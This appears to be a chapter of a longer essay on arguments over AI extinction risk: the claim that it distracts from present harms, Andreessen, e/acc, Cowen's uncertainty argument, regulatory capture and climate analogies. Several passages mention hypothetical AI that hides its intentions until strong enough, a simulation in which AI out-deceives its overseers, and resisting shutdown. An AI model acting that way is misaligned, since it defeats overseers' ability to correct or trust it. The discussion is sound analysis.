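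Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used an AI model to extract the harms mentioned in 42,853 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental ones. Extinction did not dominate the coverage, though these counts cannot show whether stories about it displaced others.

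Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers moving away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, and welcomes the shift because resources were limited. Some legislators had already taken up the critics' objection. The House of Lords had warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

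### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues thought critics had mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, without setting out its steps. They reconstructed it as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives come to dominate public debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
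   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction was causing it and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives were prominent too, but they already had money and influence, and the tobacco and energy industries had dominated policy debates by playing down risks.

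They found little evidence that companies steered discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. The veto is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawmakers had already spent time passing the bill.

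They also rejected the second premise as stated, because attention to one risk can spread to others. But they accepted that some distraction was possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

They judged the argument largely unsupported. They were right that its defenders had given little evidence of cause and effect, but their own evidence was not much stronger. They relied heavily on the Effective Altruism Forum study, so their verdict does not independently confirm that study's findings. One of them, Risto Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. Their list of effects also omits Buolamwini's simpler point that time and money are limited.

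### Why the two camps became hostile

By 2022 people who worked on present harms usually called their field AI ethics, and those who worked on existential risk called theirs AI safety. Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI that year to work on safety, had thought the terms meant much the same thing until he learned that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, tried to explain the hostility in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

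Häggström thought the main cause of the conflict was real or perceived competition for attention and resources. He had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but nearly all such demands came from the AI ethics side. Critics can answer that people who warn of extinction already have the media's attention and so don't need to ask for it.

He argued that the demand for quiet about extinction makes sense only if the danger is not real, and that ethicists rarely gave good reasons for thinking it isn't. He therefore looked for psychological explanations, which he called the most speculative part of his essay. He suggested that speakers who often open talks by mocking science fiction may come to believe their own jokes, and that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. Safety researchers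 had also often appealed to future generations thousands or millions of years away, which may have made the problem seem less urgent than the researchers believed it was.

The last suggestion fits what Gebru and colleagues wrote, since they blamed the pause letter on longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. The suggestion about privilege is harder to accept. When one reader of the Effective Altruism Forum study proposed something similar, another replied that the same critics would support action against nuclear war and extreme climate change, which could also kill everyone.

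Some critics gave reasons for their objection. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, that language models produce fluent text without understanding or reasoning. They added that nobody could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4's abilities because the company would not describe its training data. Their claim about reasoning became much harder to defend as the models improved, but their complaint about secrecy did not depend on that claim.

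Häggström also partly conceded a point to Émile Torres, who coined the label TESCREAL for a cluster of futurist movements and argued that people in AI safety were not so different from those who wanted to build superintelligence quickly. Häggström had once found this absurd. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement and were still racing ahead, and until recently safety researchers had hardly dared to propose slowing down.

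He still wanted the two camps to unite against people who wished to build AI with as few restrictions as possible. He quoted Scott Alexander's argument that people who want less racist AI and people who do not want AI to kill them have the same problem, which is that companies cannot control their systems. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise thought society should talk about both kinds of harm. On some policies, though, the two aims conflict. A commenter on the survey of 82 people pointed out that many analysts of existential risk had wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, so that there would be less of a race. That would create the kind of concentrated power that Acemoglu and Gebru were warning about.

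## The case that slowing AI is the greater danger

Fear of concentrated power also led some people to oppose nearly all restrictions on AI. They expected AI to do so much good that slowing it down would be more dangerous than building it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case to a wide audience on 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction was published. His essay of about 7,000 words, *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared on the website of his firm, a16z. According to Shin (2023) in Fortune, he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

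The second premise below is one that Andreessen stated more plainly later that year. The whole argument runs as follows:

1. AI will bring enormous benefits, because intelligence improves almost everything people do.
2. Every year of delay therefore costs lives and wealth.
3. People have panicked about most important new technologies, and the disasters they feared mostly did not happen.
4. Restrictions would protect large companies from competition or let China take the lead.

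Conclusion: slowing AI is more dangerous than building it quickly.

### Benefits, panics and rivals

Andreessen thought AI was quite possibly the best thing civilisation had ever created, and called its development a moral obligation. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he wrote that any slowdown would cause deaths and that letting people die for lack of AI was a form of murder. Goertzel had said much the same about his grandmother in 2010, half jokingly.

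Andreessen's conclusion holds only if the risk of extinction is very small or delay would barely reduce it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, so a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points, or about a thirteenth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%.

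He thought there was no such risk. The idea that AI might decide to kill people was a "category error", he wrote, because AI is mathematics and code and will no more come alive than a toaster. LeCun and Zador had made a similar argument about survival instincts, and Russell's example of the coffee robot is a reply to both arguments.

Andreessen accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He said every proposed misuse he knew of was already illegal, so he wanted governments to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. Enforcement is little help after someone has released an engineered virus, so protection would then depend mostly on defence. His main example of defence was using cryptographic signatures to expose fake videos, and it is hard to draw conclusions about viruses from that.

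His third premise rests on earlier panics over electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He admitted that a panic may contain a legitimate concern. These panics are good evidence that people exaggerate the dangers of new technology, but weaker evidence about extinction. Radio could not have killed everyone even if its critics had been right. The historical record also could not include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have survived to record it.

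Andreessen considered Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, and wanted the United States to win the race as Ronald Reagan had won the Cold War. He also argued that nobody could ban AI without a police state, because code spreads like air. These claims are hard to reconcile, because China would struggle to keep AI to itself if it spreads that easily. One country can dominate AI only if AI depends on something scarcer than code, which governments might be able to restrict.

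### Effective accelerationism

A group of pseudonymous Twitter users had been making a more ambitious version of the argument for a year. In May 2022 an account called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and several users asked what it was, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Forbes later identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. His followers called their opponents "doomers" or "decels". Andreessen added "e/acc" to his profile.

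Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Living things survive by capturing energy and turning it into entropy (roughly, disorder), and they argued from physics that the universe favours whatever does this best. They saw evolution, intelligence and capitalism as examples of the same process, since markets move resources towards the companies that use them well. They wanted people to speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

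A reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. The doctor explains that the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem and spends the appointment describing the nitrogen cycle. The objection is sound, because something isn't desirable just because it tends to happen.

Their argument against regulation can be made without the physics, however. It uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they stated it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, so the average is two. Three-quarters of the next generation will then come from the second half. If offspring take after their parents, the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at two.

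Jezos and bayeslord applied this to companies and technologies. They argued that regulators reduce variety, which leaves society with fewer experiments to choose from. They also argued that officials have to rely on simple models of a system too complex to control, and that officials' mistakes affect everyone under them.

This is a good argument for allowing experiments that fail on a small scale. Selection works because the failures die out while others survive, so it couldn't work after an experiment that killed everyone. Fisher's theorem also doesn't show that whatever spreads is good for people, since a flu virus can be very fit in his sense.

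The movement's founders had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and expected it to leave biology behind in order to reach the stars. They did not insist that humans should be the ones to survive. Andreessen recommended the same policy, but promised that people would go on owning and controlling AI.

In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the e/acc movement's manifesto, which claims that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If that were true, regulators could do little harm and a movement to oppose them would be unnecessary.

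### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also wanted to press ahead, but he did not claim to know that AI was safe. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March, he argued that AI would change the world as profoundly as printing had. He thought that nobody in Gutenberg's time could have foreseen the Industrial Revolution or Mao's Red Book, and that people had been equally unable to predict the effects of fire and fossil fuels.

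Cowen concluded that the right response to predictions of doom was "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He also suspected that people who argue about the future for long enough become pessimistic whatever the facts are, because it is much easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a working future would fit together. He still supported alignment research and had funded some of it.

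Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine, and called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would know what it was going to do, and that would be no reason to relax.

Alexander looked for a better argument in the essay and considered three. Cowen might have meant that no major invention has ever killed everyone, so the chance that the next one will is close to zero. Alexander answered that a more intelligent species had replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, and that by this comparison the chance would be about 100%. Cowen needed to explain why one comparison was better than the other, but he had not done so.

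Cowen might also have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But those futures need not be equally likely, and anyone can lengthen the list with far-fetched ones, such as aliens who give away gingerbread. Or he might have meant that a danger counts as zero until it is proven. Alexander compared this to doctors announcing that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

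Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and asked for Cowen's figure. He also wrote that a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule has the same fault as the list of futures, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing would give "AI kills everyone" a 50% chance, but only a third if the options are that AI kills everyone, makes everyone rich or changes very little. The starship example is a good reason not to treat uncertainty as safety, but it doesn't support 33% or any other number.

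Cowen's essay already contained his best answer. He expected readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, and he replied that staying on the ground was not an option. He argued that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so people would face radical uncertainty whatever they did about AI and might as well get something in return. AI could help with other existential risks, and if America waited, the world might get a Chinese version of the alignment problem instead. The starship story doesn't address this argument, because nobody in it has to choose between the ship and something else.

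Even if advanced AI is unavoidable, people can ask for safety checks first. The end of the old stability does not show that going fast is as safe as going slowly. Cowen also expected the good to considerably outweigh the bad, and he thought international cooperation was not a realistic option. Seven months later the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, though it did not commit either of them to slow down. If nobody can foresee the effects of such a large change, Cowen's optimism deserves as little weight as Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

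### Who has to make the case

Much of this quarrel was about the burden of proof, as it had been between Goertzel and Tallinn. Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI were offering and what would prove it false. He complained that they mostly answered, "You can't prove it won't happen!" Cowen, who also wanted a mathematical model, argued in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that they needed a more convincing case. He thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state in response to an uncertain danger. Alexander replied in effect that anyone who calls the danger remote has to argue for that too.

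Andreessen and Cowen assumed that people may build things unless someone has a good reason to stop them, while those worried about extinction assumed that nobody may risk everyone's life. Uncertainty about the danger is not enough to choose between these assumptions, but it helps to compare the consequences of being wrong. A society that delays AI for no good reason loses some lives and wealth but can start again later, whereas extinction is permanent. This favours caution, provided that the delay would reduce the risk and that governments would give up their new powers afterwards. Andreessen especially doubted the second condition, and imagined a world government watching every computer.

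One blogger tried to answer with evidence. *AI risks* (2023), posted three days after Cowen's essay, points out that computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and conversation without asking anyone not to shut them down. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved, the company stopped it easily. This evidence bears on AI more directly than the history of printing does, but the programs of March 2023 mostly answered questions and had few means of resisting anyone.

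Cowen later looked for evidence in what people worried about AI did with their money. At a conference in Berkeley, many of them told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI would hide its intentions. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he replied that they were predicting that their own arguments would never persuade investors, since markets would fall before the end if investors were persuaded. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggested that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble in which they could collect.

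The suggestion is a fair challenge to people who expect a visible disaster soon, but a weaker one to those who think the danger is moderate and distant. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of catastrophe over 30 years and expects a market crash to come first in half of those cases. Betting $5,000 a year on a crash would cost $150,000 for a 5% chance of a payout, so the payout would have to be $3 million to break even. In any case, people's investments are evidence of what they believe, not of whether AI is dangerous.

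### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Andreessen explained it using Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was harmful, while bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. As a modern example, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but which he said had made them bigger. He suspected that many AI safety researchers were bootleggers too, because they were paid to warn about AI's dangers.

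In late October 2023, just before the summit at Bletchley Park, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Around the same time, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

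The companies cannot have invented the fear, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger in the early 2000s, before any of the three existed. Cowen had mocked the arguments for being eleven years old, which would date them to 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it.

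Many people who worried about AI were also hostile to the companies their warnings supposedly helped. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalls people asking how he could defend OpenAI's existence when it had helped start the race they had been trying to prevent.

It is harder to tell from the dates how companies used the fear once it existed. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to license the most capable AI systems. According to *AI #13*, OpenAI repeated his testimony in a statement, targeting large training runs and warning against burdening small developers. A licensing threshold based on the size of training runs would have exempted most start-ups, but any company that grew enough to challenge OpenAI would have crossed it. If a licence cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the licence, while a company with $20 million in revenue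 would spend half.

Rules like these could favour large companies even if everyone who proposed them was sincere. Andreessen accepted this, writing that the Baptists may be genuine and right and still give cover to the bootleggers. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to read a licensing bill closely, but it has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. The accusers also had money at stake. TIME reported that Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away models that a licensing law might have restricted.

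## The comparison with climate change

People arguing about climate change had already disputed who must prove a danger and who profits from doubting it. People on every side of the AI debate borrowed from that dispute, but for different purposes, and the comparison suits some of those purposes much better than others.

### A rival for attention

In 2010, when multifoliaterose asked SIAI to compare AI with other existential risks, some LessWrong commenters made the comparison themselves. One listed nuclear war, global warming, asteroids and supervolcanoes as dangers that already existed and that people understood relatively well. The commenter thought that worrying about unfriendly AI was, by comparison, "a bit beside the point".

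Another reader explained why climate change got more attention, but did not rank it as the greater threat to human survival. The reader argued that climate policy benefits from "a single clear observable mechanism already in progress", which resembles pollution problems that people have dealt with before, and that most of the reasons for preventing warming hold even if it could never kill everyone. The reader thought AI risk was beginning to get attention in a similar way, through concern about lesser dangers such as military drones.

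A third commenter doubted that warming could end humanity. The commenter argued that a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus was extremely unlikely in the next few thousand years, and that people could still live near the poles even if temperatures rose by 20 or 30 degrees Fahrenheit. The commenter worried more that if society collapsed for any reason, the survivors might not find enough easily reached coal and oil to rebuild industry. A permanent collapse would count as existential under Bostrom's definition, so the gap between the risks from AI and climate change was narrower than it first looked.

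Someone else tried to quantify the gap, using Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years in settling space. If a disaster would set civilisation back by 10,000 years without ending it, cutting its chance by ten percentage points would save 1,000 expected years, which is worth only as much as cutting existential risk by 0.0001 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but it won't persuade anyone who cares mainly about the next century. It also doesn't show that a donation to SIAI would have reduced existential risk by even that much.

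The commenter who put global warming first had good reason to be more certain of it, because a danger already under way is easier to believe in and to study. That does not make it larger than a danger that has yet to appear.

### Alexander's reply to Acemoglu

In a 2021 op-ed, Acemoglu described the harm AI was already doing and told readers to stop worrying about superintelligence. Scott Alexander tested this logic on Astral Codex Ten by applying it to climate change. He imagined someone arguing that because warming already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine and global instability by 2100. He also made up an economic version, in which a 0.5% fall in the Dow proves that no crash is coming.

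A commenter named Eugene Norman thought the analogy failed. He wrote that future warming is the same process as present warming, "but accelerated", whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI will lead to superintelligence. He was sure it would not, because he believed algorithms do not become self-aware.

Alexander answered him in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He doubted that self-awareness mattered, since computers without it already beat people at chess and Go. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim, and added that a submarine can fire nuclear missiles whether or not it really swims.

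He also thought there was no sharp division between narrow and general AI. A formula that helps a court decide on parole will never do anything else, but the learning program that produced a champion Go player also taught itself chess and shogi, and Alexander expected researchers to keep widening the range of things such programs could learn. Another reader objected that this assumed all progress led toward general intelligence. Alexander thought the path was fairly straight, because human brains look much like larger rat brains. He conceded that progress might stall, perhaps because machines lacked something like human motivation and attention.

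Norman was right that the two cases differ, but the op-ed's argument still fails. Alexander only needed to show that present harm is not evidence against later harm, which is true even when the two are unrelated. For example, a man with a broken leg can still get cancer. Norman's point does rule out the opposite inference, that AI's present harms are evidence of a later catastrophe. That inference is sound for warming because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to an effect that scientists can already measure.

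Some readers then restated Acemoglu's argument without the bad logic, as the familiar point that public attention is limited. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander agreed that this version might make sense. The remaining disagreement was about how attention works, which an analogy with climate change could not settle.

### Manufactured doubt

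In 2018 Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, asked whether companies might one day spread doubt about superintelligence as others had about tobacco and global warming. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as preventing regulation. One statement can serve both aims. The tobacco companies of the 1950s only had to persuade officials and the public that the science was unsettled, without proving that cigarettes were safe. Other industries later did the same over acid rain and global warming.

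Baum found only hints of this in the AI debate. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most argued politely. He suspected that some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding when earlier grand predictions failed. Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, were sceptics whose businesses might face regulation. But a survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence had found only two that dismissed the risk. Baum also knew of a writer who had cited the prospect of superintelligence as a reason not to worry about global warming.

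He nevertheless thought that a campaign of doubt could work better against warnings about AI than it had against climate science. The people who know most about AI also build it, and he compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. A company would not need to pay for sceptics, because the field already had plenty of sincere ones to quote. Several of the companies also controlled social networks and search engines. Outsiders would find the dispute over AI harder to settle, because it lacked an equivalent of the simple laboratory experiment that lets anyone demonstrate the core physics of climate science.

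Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right. A sceptic's motives are a reason to check their claims, but do not make those claims false.

### The word "denier"

In June 2023, a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter "AI #14" proposed calling people who were not worried about AI "deniers", as in climate change deniers. Yudkowsky had asked for a name for them that was as short as "doomer" and implied the same amount of respect. The reader thought a neutral observer would not find "denier" harsher than "doomer".

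Another reader objected that the word implied a large body of evidence that did not exist, and guessed that climate science had trillions of data points and AI risk perhaps a hundred. The first reader replied that nobody had to believe in certain doom, but that it was irrational, or at least uninformed, to reject the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The critic accepted the statement but still rejected the word.

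A third reader thought the two disputes differed in kind, because climate deniers reject measurements, while many AI optimists agree that AI is advancing rapidly and want more of it. Someone replied that opponents of climate policy also describe the change as good, for example when they point out that plants grow faster with more carbon dioxide.

The critic made the stronger argument, although both figures were guesses and a count of data points means little by itself. A trillion thermometer readings matter because a theory connects them to a forecast. Denial means rejecting what others have shown, and in 2023 nobody had shown how likely AI was to end humanity. The label also erases Baum's distinction, because it covers both a researcher with an argument about engineering and a lobbyist paid to confuse legislators.

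By 2026 people were using the same word against critics of AI in general. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) complained about "The rise of AI denialism", an article by Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company. It objected that calling opponents denialists lets people avoid dealing with their views, an objection that was just as valid in 2023.

### The tobacco comparison reversed

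In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making in Europe, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives. He recounts how American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to keep asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead advertise a distant catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He adds that technology companies still use the tobacco industry's method elsewhere. When Meta and YouTube were accused of designing addictive products, their experts told the court that the evidence was too weak.

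Kayser-Bril relies mainly on timing. None of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 observed one. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would also fit if the executives were worried and would not stop unless their rivals did. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked than that they planned it at a secret meeting. Baum had already written in 2018 that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

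If a company can profit from playing the danger either down or up, people can't judge how large the danger is from what the company says. Tobacco companies were caught misleading the public because researchers outside the industry had evidence about smoking and cancer, but nobody had comparable evidence about extinction from AI.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen's main complaint on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 was about that missing evidence. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes him at length. He said that anyone who feared COVID or climate change could look at many models, decide whether to accept their assumptions and see how well they fit the data. But after some 20 years of serious discussion of extinction from AI, he said, "there isn't a single model done". He said he was not dismissing the idea, only inviting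 its supporters to join "the discourse of science".

A simple epidemic model is an example of what he was asking for. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Health officials can compare that forecast with real case counts, discover that it is badly wrong because each person infects only 1.5 others on average, and correct it to about 58.

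The post also pointed to a prediction market where people could bet on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model of the risk. Because Cowen was the judge, the market price could show how hard bettors thought he was to satisfy, but it was not evidence about AI.

One commenter thought Cowen was asking for the impossible. Ten million years ago, the commenter argued, nobody could have built a model, testable against data, of the threat that chimpanzees' descendants would pose to ground sloths' descendants. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate. A forecaster would have needed to invent a story in which chimpanzees' descendants made weapons, and Cowen would not have called that a model.

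Another commenter offered $300 for a model of one part of the problem, the relation between the effort put into improving an AI and the resulting improvement. The commenter gave two examples of self-improvement. In the video game Factorio, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, can produce a faster version of itself, but the gains soon run out. If every round adds 10% to the current speed, 50 rounds make a program about 117 times faster. If the first round adds 10% of the original speed and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20%.

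The commenter wanted someone to find out which pattern AI followed, using records of how much chip factories and AI systems had improved for a given investment. The model would also have to fit history, so if it implied that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982, it needed more work. This reply came closest to what Cowen had asked for, but it only described how to build a model.

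Someone else did build a simulation, in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The builder sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That was fair, because the collapse follows from the assumption that AI's ability to deceive eventually exceeds people's ability to oversee it, which is the point in dispute.

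Others thought that supporters had already met the challenge with models that divide the danger into steps and give each a probability, as Carlsmith had done in 2021. The objection was that an economist would want to see how a disaster results from the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves. A defender of the step-by-step approach replied that no field works entirely that way. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody has an equation for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb, so analysts consult experts and run war games. For COVID, equations described the spread of the virus, but forecasts of public behavior relied on looser reasoning and often failed.

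These replies did not settle the matter because none of them combined explicit assumptions with data that could prove the assumptions wrong. Carlsmith's steps were explicit, but his probabilities were his own judgements. The story about the sloths explained why the data were missing but did not supply any. But Cowen had argued two months earlier that nobody can foresee the effects of a change as large as AI, and if so, no model could have passed his test.

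One sceptic suggested an easier test, also taken from climate change. The sceptic argued that doubters accepted global warming because the theory predicted that harm would increase gradually with temperature, and it did. If capable AI is dangerous, harm should likewise increase as AI becomes more capable and more people use it. This is a fair test of Carlsmith's version of the argument, which predicts smaller disasters before a large one, but it cannot test Yudkowsky's, in which a dangerous system may behave well until it is strong enough to win. Climate scientists never had to defend a theory that, like Yudkowsky's, predicted no early harm.

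### What climate scientists had to go on

The table sets out what each field could offer a doubter in 2023.

| | Climate change | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Observed warming, and evidence of how past changes in temperature affected living things | The behaviour of existing systems, which may differ greatly from future ones |
| Theory | Shared physics of how greenhouse gases trap heat | No agreed account of how intelligence grows or how a machine acquires goals |
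| Models | Many, tested against data | Estimates from judgement, and simulations without data |
| Official assessment | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 | No equivalent body |

A self-described layperson on one forum thought the last difference weakened the case for AI risk. The Charney report, an early scientific assessment of warming, came out in 1979, and the vast majority of climate experts agreed within 15 years. Some AI researchers had been warning about AI since about 2000 and had persuaded far fewer of their colleagues. The layperson asked why so many experts rejected the arguments if they were good.

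Another member answered that climate scientists had not been especially quick, since 1979 was more than a century after the Industrial Revolution. The member added that climate scientists could show people a graph with a trend line, while AI researchers had none of the same quality. A third member blamed the subject, saying that arguments about AI and extinction used informal terms and were closer to philosophy than to science, and that philosophers disagree for centuries.

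These answers explain why experts might not agree even if the danger were real, but they do not show that it is real. A layperson who could not follow the arguments would still have had no consensus to rely on. Setting up a panel like the IPCC would not have created one, because the IPCC reported an agreement that scientists had reached from measurements and physics.

### Which danger is more urgent

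Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had just left Google so he could speak freely when he compared the two risks in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). He said he did not want to devalue climate change, which was also a huge risk, but AI "might end up being more urgent". This is a weaker claim than the one in the title of Daniel's *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023), because a smaller danger can be more urgent if it arrives sooner or if nobody knows what to do about it.

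The second reason came from Hinton, who said the remedy for climate change was obvious, "just stop burning carbon", while for AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". But one of Alexander's commenters had pointed out that AI risk has an equally simple remedy, not building AI, and that the tricky part is enforcing it. A halt to burning carbon would also be hard to enforce. Hinton's contrast holds only for people who want to keep the technology's benefits. Engineers can replace a coal plant with wind turbines and still supply electricity, but nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that was certain to be safe.

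Ben Garfinkel had already suggested, in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022), why people might rank AI above climate change even if AI was the smaller danger. Garfinkel observed that people who study existential risks worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. Suppose they first give each of ten possible catastrophes a 10% chance of ending humanity, then study nine closely and rule out eight. The tenth is too obscure to study, so it stays at 10% and now ranks above those eight.

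Garfinkel thought this was roughly what had happened. People who study climate change can use models with some record of success and evidence about how humans and other species coped with past climates, while people who study AI have loose analogies, programs that play video games and the single example of human evolution. He expected that clearer thinking would probably make AI look less dangerous. He did not conclude that the worry was irrational, because nobody had yet done that thinking and there was a small chance it would make AI look more dangerous. His argument weakens the case for ranking AI first, but it doesn't support ranking climate change first.

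The extinction statement of May 2023 compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but not with climate change. In his Bloomberg column *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen argued that even these two were poor choices. He called pandemics a "political stinker", because the United States was still unprepared for the next one after more than a million deaths, and said nuclear war was hardly a major political issue. He also complained that the statement recommended nothing, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have specific advice on how to deflect it. He predicted that capitalism would package AI risk as it had packaged climate risk, with slogans about AI safety on T-shirts.

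These objections are about how well the statement works as politics. Congress's record of preparing for pandemics does not affect whether AI could kill as many people as a pandemic. The complaint about advice is stronger, and it matches Hinton's admission that he did not know what people should do.

### Incentives, evidence and party politics

The comparison holds best for incentives. Burning coal and building AI both profit whoever does them and spread the risk over everyone else, and in both cases countries fear that if they hold back, others will not. Hinton told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't". The history of climate policy is therefore a reasonable guide to how companies and governments might behave, but a poor one to how dangerous AI is. Scientists settled the basic question about warming with physics and measurement, and in 2023 there was no equivalent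 way to settle the debate over AI.

In a later forum discussion, someone proposed using the comparison to persuade people on the left, since in both cases the threat is not yet obvious but experts warn that it will come if nothing changes. Several replies advised against it. One commenter feared that people on the right would oppose action on AI as soon as they heard it compared to climate change. Another had the strong impression that technology experts did not want to be associated with environmentalists. A third preferred to compare AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous, where laboratories also promise benefits and ask the public to trust them with the risks.

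The commenters offered no evidence that the comparison would divide people by party, but Cowen had seen a similar problem in the extinction statement. Many of its best-known signatories lived on the West Coast, and hardly any came from the Midwest or the South. He thought that someone who knew only the list of names might regard AI safety as a left-wing cause, though he did not see it that way himself.

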